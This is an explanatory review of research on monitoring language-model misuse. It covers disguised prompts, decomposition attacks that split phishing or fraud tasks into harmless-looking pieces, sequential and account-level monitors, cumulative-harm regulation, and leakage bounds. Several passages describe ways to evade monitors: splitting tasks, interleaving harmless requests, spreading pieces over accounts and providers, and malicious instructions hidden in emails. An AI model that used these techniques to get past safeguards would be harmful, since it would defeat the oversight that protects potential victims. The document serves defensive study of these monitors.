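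Guessing would give 25%, so the raw scores understate the losses. The first disguise cut the model's advantage over guessing from 49 points to 7, a loss of about 85%, and the second cut it to 24, a loss of about half. The disguises might hinder someone following a long laboratory procedure even more, since one wrong step can ruin all of it.

The main reason not to rely on this effect is that one disguise preserved more than three times as much of the advantage as the other, so an attacker can keep looking for one that preserves even more. A strong model with half its ability may also outperform a weak model with all of its ability, so the protection shrinks as models improve. Neither disguise made answers unreadable without their prompts, so the experiment did not measure how much ability is lost with the kind of disguise that exchange classifiers are meant to catch.

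The 13 methods that succeeded against the earlier system are more direct evidence. On most of the questions, each produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Detail doesn't guarantee accuracy, so some of those answers may have contained serious mistakes, but the disguises had clearly not reduced them to nonsense.

This penalty, whatever its size, affects only people who disguise their requests. A chatbot that wrongly tells a patient to double a dose does so in plain language, so it loses no fluency.

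## Can a monitor recognise a harmful task split over one conversation?

An exchange classifier compares an answer with the prompt that produced it, but the context a monitor needs may be spread over many earlier messages. Suppose a user gives an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as email and a web browser) five tasks, one at a time: find a company's staff login page, draft a notice from the company's IT department, open an email account, send the notice to employees and save their replies. An IT department could have an honest reason for each request, but together they may amount to phishing, which means tricking people into handing over their passwords.

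Fragmentation within one conversation means making a set of requests that together achieve a harmful goal, although none does so alone. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from attacks in which a user gradually works up to a forbidden request. When a task is divided, there may be no single answer that the model should have refused to give.

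### Judging each request alone

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested what guardrail models make of such requests when they see them singly. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks for agents, such as falsifying audit records or invoices. The researchers divided these into 1,522 subtasks, about six per task, and showed each subtask to three guardrail models without the rest of its task. One person also judged a random sample of 150:

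| Guardrail model | Subtasks labelled harmless | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 97.3% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 97.0% | 97.3% |

Each model flagged only about 41 to 53 subtasks. Even if every flag fell in a different task, at least 79% of the tasks would have passed without a flag. A more accurate guardrail model would hardly help, because the person mostly agreed that the subtasks looked harmless. But the researchers had written the subtasks to look harmless and used this test to check that they did, so the figures don't show how often guardrail models would miss the divided tasks that real users submit.

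Most of the agents themselves also rarely refused split tasks. Six of the seven that Kothamasu and colleagues tested refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when they received them whole, but only 6% to 17% when they received them in pieces, even though declining a single piece counted as refusing the task. The researchers cleared the agents' history after each piece, so each piece was in effect a separate conversation. An agent that remembered the earlier requests might have refused more often.

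### Reading the conversation so far

A sequential monitor rereads the conversation as it grows. Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed one in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), which also introduced DecomposedHarm, a dataset of divided tasks. According to Pramod and colleagues, this monitor reads all the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. It stops the conversation once the probability crosses a threshold. Chen, Joshi and colleagues compared ten language models as monitors. Small models given worked examples, or told to reason step by step, beat reasoning models and cost much less. Inserting unrelated harmless requests made the harmful tasks harder to recognise.

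Pramod and colleagues tried nine of the same prompts on their own benchmark, with Gemma 4, a small model from Google, as the monitor. With the simplest prompt, Gemma caught 94% of harmful conversations while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. With the four prompts that included worked examples, it could not meet that limit, because it gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations. Step-by-step reasoning improved Gemma's detection slightly but made it write 49 to 80 times as much. The same reasoning made another model, Qwen3.6, write 38 to 113 times as much and slightly worsened its detection.

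Rereading also costs more as the conversation grows. If a conversation has *N* messages of ℓ tokens each, a monitor that rereads everything after each message processes:

tokens read = ℓ + 2ℓ + … + *N*ℓ = ℓ × *N*(*N* + 1) / 2

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every message processes 46,500 tokens for 30 messages of 100 tokens, compared with 3,000 for a monitor that reads each message once. For 300 such messages, it processes about 4.5 million tokens, compared with 30,000. An operator can reduce the computation by checking only after the agent's messages, or by using a smaller model. Even a monitor with 2 billion parameters separated harmful from harmless conversations well in Pramod and colleagues' tests.

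More history does not always improve a monitor's judgement. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a test on 72 records of agents at work, 38 of which contained a violation. When a language model could also see three steps of context, it detected 22 of the 38, only slightly more than without the context, and wrongly flagged 16 of the 34 safe records, also an increase. The extra context had made it more likely to flag records in general, whether or not they were safe. Another monitor treated each record as a series of moves between levels of risk and calculated how likely each level was to lead to a violation. It detected 36 violations and wrongly flagged four safe records. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that a monitor needs both access to the history and a way to weigh it.

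A monitor must also have access to all the relevant history, and Sun and colleagues show that it does not when the pieces arrive through accounts that the service cannot link. Very long histories also make detection harder, because guardrail models miss more harmful content as harmless text accumulates.

### When does a conversation become harmful?

Most tests measure only whether a monitor flags a harmful conversation at some point, but Pramod and colleagues also measured when it does. They took 582 harmful split tasks and 583 ordinary ones from DecomposedHarm, which contains only the users' requests. The harmful tasks had 3 to 13 requests, typically seven. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and made up the results of its tool calls, so no real agent did anything harmful. The full benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic records, including further versions of these conversations and tests of a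 second kind of attack.

The researchers credit a monitor with good timing only if its first flag falls inside the harm window. The window opens with the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. Only the first flag counts, because a live monitor would stop the conversation there.

One of their conversations resembles the phishing example and has 72 messages, numbered from 0. The agent drafts the deceptive email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It later collects the passwords from the replies, logs in to the company's system and, at message 68, sends financial data to an outsider. The window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 14 is early, because an unsent draft has not harmed anyone, and a flag at message 71 is late. Most windows are much shorter, with a median of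 10 messages.

The monitors rated how suspicious messages were, and each conversation's score was its highest rating, which is the maximum rule again. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well these scores separated harmful from harmless conversations. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC | Recall | First flag inside the window |
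|---|---|---|---|
| One agent message at a time | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole history; judges the overall intention | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole history; judges the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations picked from the history | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

*Results of Pramod and colleagues with Gemma 4 as the monitor. Recall and timing each use the best threshold that flags at most 10% of harmless conversations.*

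Reading the history improves detection. It reduced the share of harmful conversations that the monitor missed from 22% to about 4%, and it raised the AUROC for all nine monitor models tested both with and without the history. But the monitor with the highest AUROC had the worst timing in the table, with its first flag falling inside the window in only 17% of harmful conversations.

The monitor with the best timing makes two calls to the language model. The first picks out at least five suspicious or reassuring quotations from the history, and the second judges the agent from those quotations and the user's first message. Even so, only half of this monitor's first flags fell inside the window. With Qwen3.6 as the monitor, the best result was 54%.

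A monitor reading one message at a time caught 78% of tasks whose parts are supposed to look harmless. This is possible because a step can be harmful even if it falls short of the final goal. When the agent logs in with a stolen password, for example, a monitor can see that something is wrong without reading the earlier messages. Many of these conversations are therefore easier to catch than the subtasks in DecompBench, where the researchers tried to make every piece look innocent.

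### Why most mistimed flags are early

The next table shows where the first flags fell when Pramod and colleagues set each threshold beforehand on separate harmless conversations:

| What the monitor reads and judges | Early | Inside the window | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent message at a time | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% |
| The whole history; judges the overall intention | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
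| The whole history; judges the agent's latest action | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% |
| Quotations picked from the history | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% |

*Harmful conversations only, with Gemma 4 as the monitor.*

Late flags are rare, so the agent seldom finishes the task before a monitor flags it. The researchers examined 21 of the early flags. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email or gathering details about a private person. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the window should have opened sooner, and one fell on a harmless step.

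Most of these early flags would have stopped the task before it did any damage. They also don't imply that the monitor interrupted many ordinary users, because the threshold separately limits flags on harmless conversations. But the agent has done less by that point, so a reviewer has weaker evidence, and a user who was only preparing something might never have gone further.

Other tests also reward early flags. *SafetyDrift* counts it as a strength that its monitor warns an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. The original DecomposedHarm test gives full credit for any flag up to the request at which the goal becomes achievable, even one on the first request. An operator who mainly wants to prevent harm should therefore give more weight to the high recall and the rarity of late flags than to the 17%.

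Judging the agent's action improved timing for two reasons. First, a monitor that judges the overall intention can flag as soon as the requests reveal a plan, while one that judges the latest action is more likely to wait until the agent does something harmful. Second, the intention monitor also scores the user's messages, and its first flag often falls on the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment, missing the window by one message.

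Pramod and colleagues separated these effects by counting only the scores on the agent's messages. With the thresholds from the first of the two tables above, the intention monitor's share inside the window rose from 17% to 41%, close to the action monitor's 43%, so about nine tenths of the difference came from which messages the monitor scored. With thresholds set beforehand, the same change raised the share from 4% to 16%, compared with 21% for the action monitor. When Qwen3.6 was the monitor, the choice of messages explained less than half of the difference. The choice of question therefore matters, but how much depends on the model and the threshold.

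What the monitor is asked to judge matters much more in the benchmark's other attack, in which an email or web page that the agent reads contains a malicious instruction. The harmless conversations in this test also contain the instruction, but in those the agent ignores it. Judging the intention of the whole conversation gave an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, while judging the agent's latest action gave 0.985.

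### Setting the threshold in advance

The best monitor's 50% figure depends on choosing the threshold that gives the best timing on the test conversations, which an operator cannot do in live use. To estimate the effect, Pramod and colleagues set thresholds on a random tenth of the harmless conversations and tested the monitors on the rest, repeating this 500 times. The share of first flags inside the window fell by 12 percentage points on average, while recall hardly changed.

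Some monitors lost much more than others. Averaged over the 500 trials, the monitor that reads quotations still did best, at 36%. The action monitor fell from 43% to 26%, below the 33% of the monitor that reads one message at a time. An operator who chose between those two by their results at the best possible timing would have picked the one that did worse on average.

Timing is sensitive to the threshold because raising it delays the first flag. Some delay can move a flag from before the window into it, but too much makes the monitor miss the conversation. An operator can use scores from harmless conversations to estimate how many false alarms there will be, but not to decide how long the monitor should wait. The tenth of the data used for calibration also contained only 58 conversations, so a few unusual ones could shift the threshold.

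Allowing a monitor to flag 10% of harmless conversations is generous, and most of these monitors could not have met a much stricter limit. With a limit of 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack had no usable threshold, because too many harmless conversations tied for the highest score. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each message one whole-number rating, which left few thresholds to choose from. When it judged the overall intention, a threshold of 9 out of 10 flagged 13.7% of harmless conversations, while a threshold of 10 flagged none of them but caught only 55% of the harmful ones.

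### Harmless interruptions and refused tasks

Pramod and colleagues also made a harder version of the harmful conversations. Between each pair of consecutive requests, they inserted a harmless request from another task with probability one half. This had little effect on Gemma. Recall fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, the AUROC changed by at most 0.012, and the share of first flags inside the window changed by between −5 and +3 points. With Qwen3.6, that share fell by as much as 9 points for some monitors.

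These interruptions dilute the task only mildly. A task with seven requests has six gaps and gains three harmless requests on average, so 70% of the requests still belong to the harmful task. The comparison may also understate how much the interruptions reduce detection. The harmful conversations grew to an average of 42 messages, but the researchers compared them with the original harmless ones, which averaged 28. Because the highest score in a conversation determines whether it is flagged, the longer conversations had more chances to trigger a flag. Adding the same number of interruptions to the harmless conversations would have removed this advantage.

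In another test, the researchers copied each harmful conversation up to the agent's first harmful commitment and replaced that step with a refusal. The agent does nothing harmful in these copies, so they count any flag as a false positive. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies on most models, at thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless conversations.

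They almost never flagged the refusal itself. Their flags came earlier, on the same preparation that had caused early flags in the other tests. The monitor that judged the overall intention did worse, flagging 82% to 99% of the refused tasks on nine of the ten models tested. On most of them it rated the refusal itself at least 8 out of 10 for suspicion. A refusal that mentions fraud is good evidence that the user intended fraud, even though it means the agent will not help.

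Whether these flags are mistakes depends on their purpose. An operator looking for malicious users might want to see them. If the purpose is to prevent harm, the flags use up reviewers' time on tasks the agent has already declined. The result also shows that a 10% limit on flags for ordinary conversations does not hold for suspicious-looking ones. A company's IT department that sends staff a fake phishing email for training could set off the same flags.

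### Training a monitor to wait

These monitors were general language models following a prompt. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor specifically to intervene at the right time. A language model labelled three points in each harmful record of an agent at work: the first visible sign of risk, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which stopping the agent would still prevent the harm. During training, the monitor received the highest reward for letting the agent continue before the first point, asking the user a question between the first and second, and stopping the agent from the second onwards.

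The researchers rewarded each decision separately by comparing it with other decisions the monitor made at the same step. With a single reward for the whole record, a monitor that missed the harm later would also be penalised for a correct early decision to continue. Streaming monitors have a similar problem when they are trained on one label per answer.

The tests covered agents' safety in general, not only divided tasks. In 59% of harmful records, the 4-billion-parameter version first intervened at the last useful step or the one before it. It intervened earlier in 20%, and too late or never in 21%. Part of the training gave the monitor descriptions of the violation at steps where it should intervene, and rules drawn from its own false alarms at safe steps. Without this feedback, it intervened that early in 23% of harmful records.

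This monitor also interrupted 20% of the harmless records, twice the limit that Pramod and colleagues set. Some other monitors looked safer only because they interrupted far more records. Two designed to judge complete records let 5% and 8% of the harmful ones proceed past the last useful step, but they flagged 65% and 59% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5, prompted but not specially trained, let 22% of the harmful records through and flagged 11.5% of the harmless ones. The trained monitor let 28% of the harmful records through, so its timing did not make it the better choice overall, although it is probably a much smaller model.

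### One model's writing and another's labels

Gemma 4 wrote every agent message and tool result in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, and it was also the monitor in both tables of their results. A model might be unusually good at judging its own writing. Monitors based on other models ranked in much the same order, so this is less likely to explain the main findings. But all the monitors were tested on the same conversations, so any peculiarity in Gemma's writing could affect every result.

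The researchers also showed Gemma the harmful goal when it wrote the agent's replies, so those replies may contain hints that a real agent's would not. To check, they had it write 50 of the conversations again without the goal. The AUROC after eight messages barely changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. This suggests the monitors were not relying on such hints, but invented tool results may differ from real ones in ways the check could not reveal.

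The timing results depend on labels from another AI model. Claude Opus 5 chose the message that opens each harm window, without seeing the task's stated goal. A second copy of Claude labelled 40 conversations and chose the same message in 37. GPT-5.6 Sol, from a different company, agreed in only 27, and it differed from Claude mainly about whether an action was harmful at all. The researchers excluded 105 of the 1,164 supposedly harmful conversations from the timing results because Claude found no concrete harm in them.

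Moving a label by one message can change the timing figures considerably. If the window opened one message earlier, the share of first flags inside it would rise from 17% to 39% for the monitor that judges the overall intention. The AUROC does not depend on where the window opens, so the evidence that reading the history improves detection is much firmer than any of the timing figures.

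## What if every piece is acceptable and only the total is harmful?

A teenager who watches forty videos a week about losing weight may begin to hate her body, even though a single video would probably do her no harm. A moderator could reasonably approve every video, and the fortieth may be no worse than the first. Social networks now have rules for this kind of harm. Chatbot companies face a related problem when someone collects harmless answers for a harmful purpose.

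### When repetition does the harm

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* includes "cumulative harm" in its definition of harm from content. Section 234 covers harm from repeatedly encountering one kind of content, or from encountering it in combination with another kind. The content may come from one user, several users, or a recommendation algorithm. Under this definition, a feed can be harmful even if every post would be acceptable alone.

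Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, applies this idea to children in *The causes and impacts of online harms to children*. It treats depression content and body stigma content, which shames people for their bodies, as harmful because of their impact in high volumes. Platforms must keep children of any age away from the most serious material, such as content that promotes suicide. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, platforms have lighter duties for body stigma and depression content, which the Act does not name.

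Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025) describes the kinds of harmful content, and its *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* sets out the measures for platforms. Much of the attention is on recommendation systems, which Ofcom calls children's main pathway to harm online. SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on protecting children under Online Safety Act 2023* says medium- and high-risk platforms must configure these systems to filter harmful content out of children's feeds. A senior Ofcom official told Figueiredo (*Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes*, 2025) that platforms must be "precautionary" and go beyond content already flagged as harmful.

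YouTube limits how often it repeatedly recommends certain kinds of video to teenagers. YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and tweens* lists three categories that are innocuous in a single view but could be a problem for some young viewers if repeated: videos that compare physical features and idealise some types, videos that idealise certain fitness levels or body weights, and videos that show social aggression, such as intimidation. YouTube introduced the limits in the United States in 2023 and later extended them worldwide. Teenagers can still search for these videos, and the system can still recommend them at least once, according to Engadget's *YouTube's new teen protections limit recommendations on potentially harmful videos*.

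The monitor has to recognise videos in the category and count them, using the platform's record of what it has recommended to each user. A false alarm only makes a teenager miss a repeated recommendation, so the monitor can be far more sensitive than one that removes videos. But the limit works only on videos that the classifier recognises. Suppose the system would have recommended 20 weight-loss videos in a week, the classifier recognises 14 of them, and the limit is three. The teenager still gets three recognised videos and six unrecognised ones, or nine in all.

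YouTube's account reports no measured effect. Ofcom published its first findings under the Act in October 2026, in its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026). That week, William's *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (2026) reported that the new measures had not significantly changed how many children suffer harm from social media. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) describes the metric as the share of children who encountered harmful content in the first nine months.

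That share could stay the same even if the rules reduced repetition. A child who used to see forty such videos a week and now sees four still counts as exposed. Some platforms may also not have followed the rules. Tate (2026) reports in *Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is investigating TikTok's child safety measures* that in July 2026 Ofcom was investigating whether TikTok does enough to protect children.

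### Can any rule on single outputs be enough?

Counting is less useful for a chatbot, because most people who ask many questions about chemistry have good reasons. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filters on a model's outputs cannot guarantee safety. They base this partly on undecidability, which means that no algorithm can answer a question correctly in every instance, and partly on composition, the assembly of a harmful whole from acceptable pieces.

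The undecidability claim is about programs. By Rice's theorem, from 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. For any calculation, someone could write a program that performs it and then deletes the user's files. That program is destructive only if the calculation finishes. A perfect detector of destructive programs could therefore tell whether any given calculation finishes, which Alan Turing had already proved no algorithm can do.

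The theorem is correct, but it is a weak argument against output monitors. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is limited, though they add that predicting what a program will do is also hard in practice. The theorem rules out only a detector that is right about every program. A monitor could still block every program that might delete files, though this would cause false alarms. The theorem also does not imply that errors are common, so a monitor could still have a recall of 99.9%. It applies equally to a program that arrives in one piece, so it does not explain why divided harm is special.

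The researchers offer another proof for answers of limited length. If the user might know any reversible code, and the model can write in it, every harmless answer could be a harmful one in code. A monitor that reads only answers must then block all of them or none. This proof treats any possibility of a hidden harmful answer as a reason to block, however unlikely. The researchers acknowledge that it does not cover monitors that read prompts and answers together, as exchange classifiers do.

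The composition claim is much more relevant. A harmful whole *w* consists of pieces *e*₁ to *e*ₙ and a structure *S*, which is the knowledge of how they fit together:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

If a monitor permits each piece and judges every output alone, it must pass all the pieces, even if it would block them combined in one output. A better classifier cannot change this. The operator could also forbid the pieces, but at some point that makes the model useless, since the pieces can be as small as single letters.

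This claim is sound, but it doesn't establish how much the chatbot contributed. Someone who can arrange letters into a dangerous instruction already knows the instruction. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the practical risk varies from case to case.

In their worst case, a chatbot has only two permitted outputs, such as "yes" and "no", and reveals one bit of a forbidden text per answer. A 60-word paragraph has about 360 characters, so at eight bits per character it would take 2,880 answers. An operator who reads or even counts the questions would have many chances to notice. The researchers think monitors with access to more information would remain vulnerable to composition, but that depends on whether the monitor can link the conversations. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

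### Measuring what the user has learned

If the danger lies in what someone can infer from many answers, an evaluator can measure how much the answers improve that person's knowledge. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, do this with multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects and a language model in the role of the user. If the model gives the correct option a probability of *p* before the conversation and *p*′ after it, then:

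leakage = *p*′ × log(*p*′ / *p*)

The logarithm measures how far the belief has moved, and the factor *p*′ gives less weight to changes that leave the belief weak. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% gives only 0.02.

Suppose a question has four options that seem equally likely to the user, and three harmless answers each rule out a different wrong option. Each answer alone raises the user's probability for the correct option from 25% to 33%, a leakage of 0.10. Together they raise it to 100%, a leakage of 1.39, almost five times the sum of the three separate leakages.

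Glukhov and colleagues derive a limit for such totals. If no single answer leaks more than ε on average, *k* answers leak at most *k* × ε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. In the example, the last answer leaks 0.69 to a user who has already ruled out two options, because it raises the probability of the correct option from 50% to 100%. The operator has to choose ε with that user in mind. Setting it at 0.10, the figure for a user who hasn't ruled out any options, would badly underestimate the total.

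One defence that respects the limit returns the model's answer with probability *t* and an empty answer otherwise:

*t* = ε / largest possible leakage from one answer

If the operator wants ten answers to leak at most 0.35 in total, each may leak 0.035. If the largest possible leakage is 0.69, *t* is about 5%, so an honest user would get an answer to about one question in 20. Planning for 20 answers instead of ten would halve *t*.

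Under the paper's more general theorem, this loss need not affect people whose questions have little to do with the dangerous knowledge. A student of French might notice nothing, while a student of toxicology could find the chatbot almost useless. The trade-off is severe partly because the guarantee must hold without any record of earlier conversations. An operator who keeps such records can restrict the users who have already collected several pieces and answer everyone else.

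A live monitor cannot calculate this leakage for a real person because it has no record of what she already knew. The measure is more useful for tests. In the experiments, average leakage was 0.38 to 0.95 when the model playing the user asked innocuous subquestions, and 0.16 to 0.43 when it overtly tried to get past the safeguards. The difference was statistically significant in three of four comparisons. Attempts typically had six messages, of which a guardrail model flagged an average of 0.03 to 0.34 when the attempt was split into subquestions and 0.13 to 2.07 when it was overt.

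### A benchmark for covert misuse

The questions in that test came from a public collection that leading models readily answer. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the collection. The test therefore shows little about whether splitting up a question gets an answer that a model would otherwise withhold.

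Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from the collection to make them more harmful, then kept only those that passed three filters: several strong models without strict safeguards agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused the question, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. Of 4,800 candidates (the counts in the appendix add up to 7,500), 4,042 passed the first filter and 1,227 the second, and they ended up with 50 biology questions. They also made 15 questions on cybersecurity.

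Agreement between models is only a proxy for correctness, since the models may share a mistake. The questions were also chosen because weak models fail them, so a weak model will gain more from help on these questions than on typical ones.

GPT-5 refused nearly all of the biology questions when asked directly and chose the right option 1.3% of the time. A weak model scored 51% by asking GPT-5 harmless-looking subquestions and combining the replies, compared with about 30% when it worked through subquestions without a strong model. The benefit depended on which other model the user had. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open model, scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help.

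The researchers then tested whether monitors could recognise the subquestions. For harmless examples, they used subquestions from the original collection, which also deals with dangerous subjects. The monitors read users' messages, not the model's answers, so the results apply to output monitors only by analogy. Judging one message at a time, Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.71 for overt attempts and 0.60 for divided questions. Training it on a fifth of the messages raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76. Even after training, it did only slightly better on divided questions than it had on overt attempts before training.

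### Judging the user instead of the message

A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier messages or conversations. The simplest version rereads a user's latest messages, but a long run of harmless ones can push the evidence out of its memory. Brown and colleagues instead keep up to 30 of the messages that the trained Llama Guard rated most suspicious, whenever the user sent them. A second classifier reads these together and decides whether the user is misusing the model. The researchers tested this on histories of 10 to 400 messages:

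| Classifier | AUROC, single messages | AUROC, most suspicious messages together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, trained on the task | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger general model gained far more, perhaps because the second step requires it to see how several messages are connected.

The false-positive rates are less clear. A table in the appendix has a column with that label, but every figure in it equals one minus the precision, which is the share of flags that were wrong. The precision figures themselves are usable:

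| Harmful share of a misuser's messages | Precision, single messages | Precision, most suspicious messages together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

*Results of Brown and colleagues at a recall of 90%.*

Between 81% and 87% of the stateful monitor's flags were wrong. Its false-positive rate depends on what share of the test users were misusers, which the table doesn't give. The rate would be 43% to 67% if one in ten were misusers, and 4% to 6% if one in a hundred were. For single messages, the first three rows imply a false-positive rate of about 54% to 60%, if the harmful share in each row was also the share of harmful messages in the test.

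The table makes the stateful monitor look better than it is, because the two columns appear to count different things. As harmful messages become rarer, precision has to fall for single messages but not for users. The last row is particularly hard to interpret. If its histories also had at most 400 messages, at least nine in ten misusers would have sent no harmful message, and the monitor could reach 90% recall only by flagging people without any evidence. The researchers conclude that adding harmless messages can still greatly increase false alarms for every classifier they tried.

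### A rare misuser and a heavy user

Suppose a monitor marks as suspicious 1% of ordinary messages and 20% of messages that are pieces of a harmful task. A single mark is weak evidence of misuse, since 63% of ordinary users who send 100 messages will get at least one, but only 0.05% will get six or more. A misuser who sends 30 pieces of a harmful task among 100 messages gets 6.7 marks on average and has a 68% chance of getting at least six. Counting marks across an account can therefore detect misuse fairly well even when the monitor is weak at judging single messages.

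Precision still depends on the base rate of misuse. If 100 of a million such accounts belong to misusers, a limit of six marks would flag 68 misusers and about 530 ordinary users, a precision of 11%. If 10,000 of the ordinary users are heavy users who send 3,000 messages each, nearly all of them would exceed six marks, and precision would fall to about 0.6%.

The operator could raise the limit for people who send more messages. Getting 50 marks in 3,000 ordinary messages is about as unlikely as getting six in 100:

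| User | Messages | Average marks | Chance of flag, limit of 6 | Chance of flag, limit raised with volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 100 | 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Misuser with 30 harmful pieces | 100 | 6.7 | 68% | 68% |
| Heavy user | 3,000 | 30 | about 100% | 0.05% |
| Misuser with 30 harmful pieces | 3,000 | 36 | about 100% | 1% |
| Toxicologist | 3,000 | 150 | about 100% | about 100% |

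*Calculated with independent errors. The monitor marks 5% of the toxicologist's messages.*

The raised limit keeps heavy users from being flagged because every unmarked message counts as evidence of innocence. For the same reason, it misses nearly every misuser who also sends thousands of harmless messages. The fixed limit catches those misusers, but only because it flags all heavy users.

Neither limit helps the toxicologist, whose ordinary work produces more marks than the misuser's task. To tell the two users apart, the monitor has to read the marked messages and judge whether they serve one harmful purpose, as the second classifier of Brown and colleagues tries to do. Heavy use makes this judgment harder, because the 30 most suspicious of 3,000 innocent messages will look worse than the 30 most suspicious of 100.

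In that design, a flag blocks all the user's later requests. For the toxicologist, this is far more serious than a missing video recommendation, and a precision of 11% would be a good reason to have a person review the account before blocking requests.

### Accounts, providers and stored messages

Monitoring by account also relies on each person using only one account. If the misuser with 100 messages instead spread the 30 pieces evenly over ten accounts with 100 messages each, the chance that any account reached six marks would fall from 68% to 3.5%.

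Brown and colleagues argue that each new account takes effort and may need another means of payment, and that switching accounts may itself look unusual. They suggest that companies could make disposable accounts harder to create by checking identity or payment details more strictly. Stricter checks would also remove some anonymity from people with good reasons to want it, such as someone asking about an illness or a violent partner.

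AI companies have reported some enforcement at the level of accounts. In a November 2025 report cited by Brown and colleagues, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which attackers split their intrusions into requests that each looked plausible alone. Anthropic identified and banned the accounts involved. This shows that account-level enforcement is possible, but Anthropic did not specify in the report how the attackers had divided their work among accounts. In a February 2025 report, OpenAI described people who used its models at each step of applying for jobs under false identities. These reports cover only cases the companies caught, so they cannot show how many the companies missed.

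Splitting the pieces among several companies' models causes the same problem as splitting them among several accounts, and no single company can solve it because each receives only some of the pieces. The user can then combine them with an open model on a private computer. Companies could share suspicious messages, but at a precision of 11%, about eight in nine of the people affected would be innocent.

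Deciding how long to keep messages involves a similar choice. A monitor can connect only the messages that the company still holds, so deleting them quickly protects users' privacy but also helps someone who spreads misuse over a long period. Storing 30 messages per user takes far less space than storing everything, but those 30 are the ones most likely to concern drugs, weapons or violence, so a leak could do a lot of damage.

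Anthropic's Clio system instead groups millions of conversation snippets to find coordinated abuse while preserving privacy. Brown and colleagues note that its developers published no detection figures and did not consider defences that judge individual users. A company could also keep only the number of marks and delete the messages. A leak would then expose much less, but the monitor could only count marks, so it would flag the toxicologist again.
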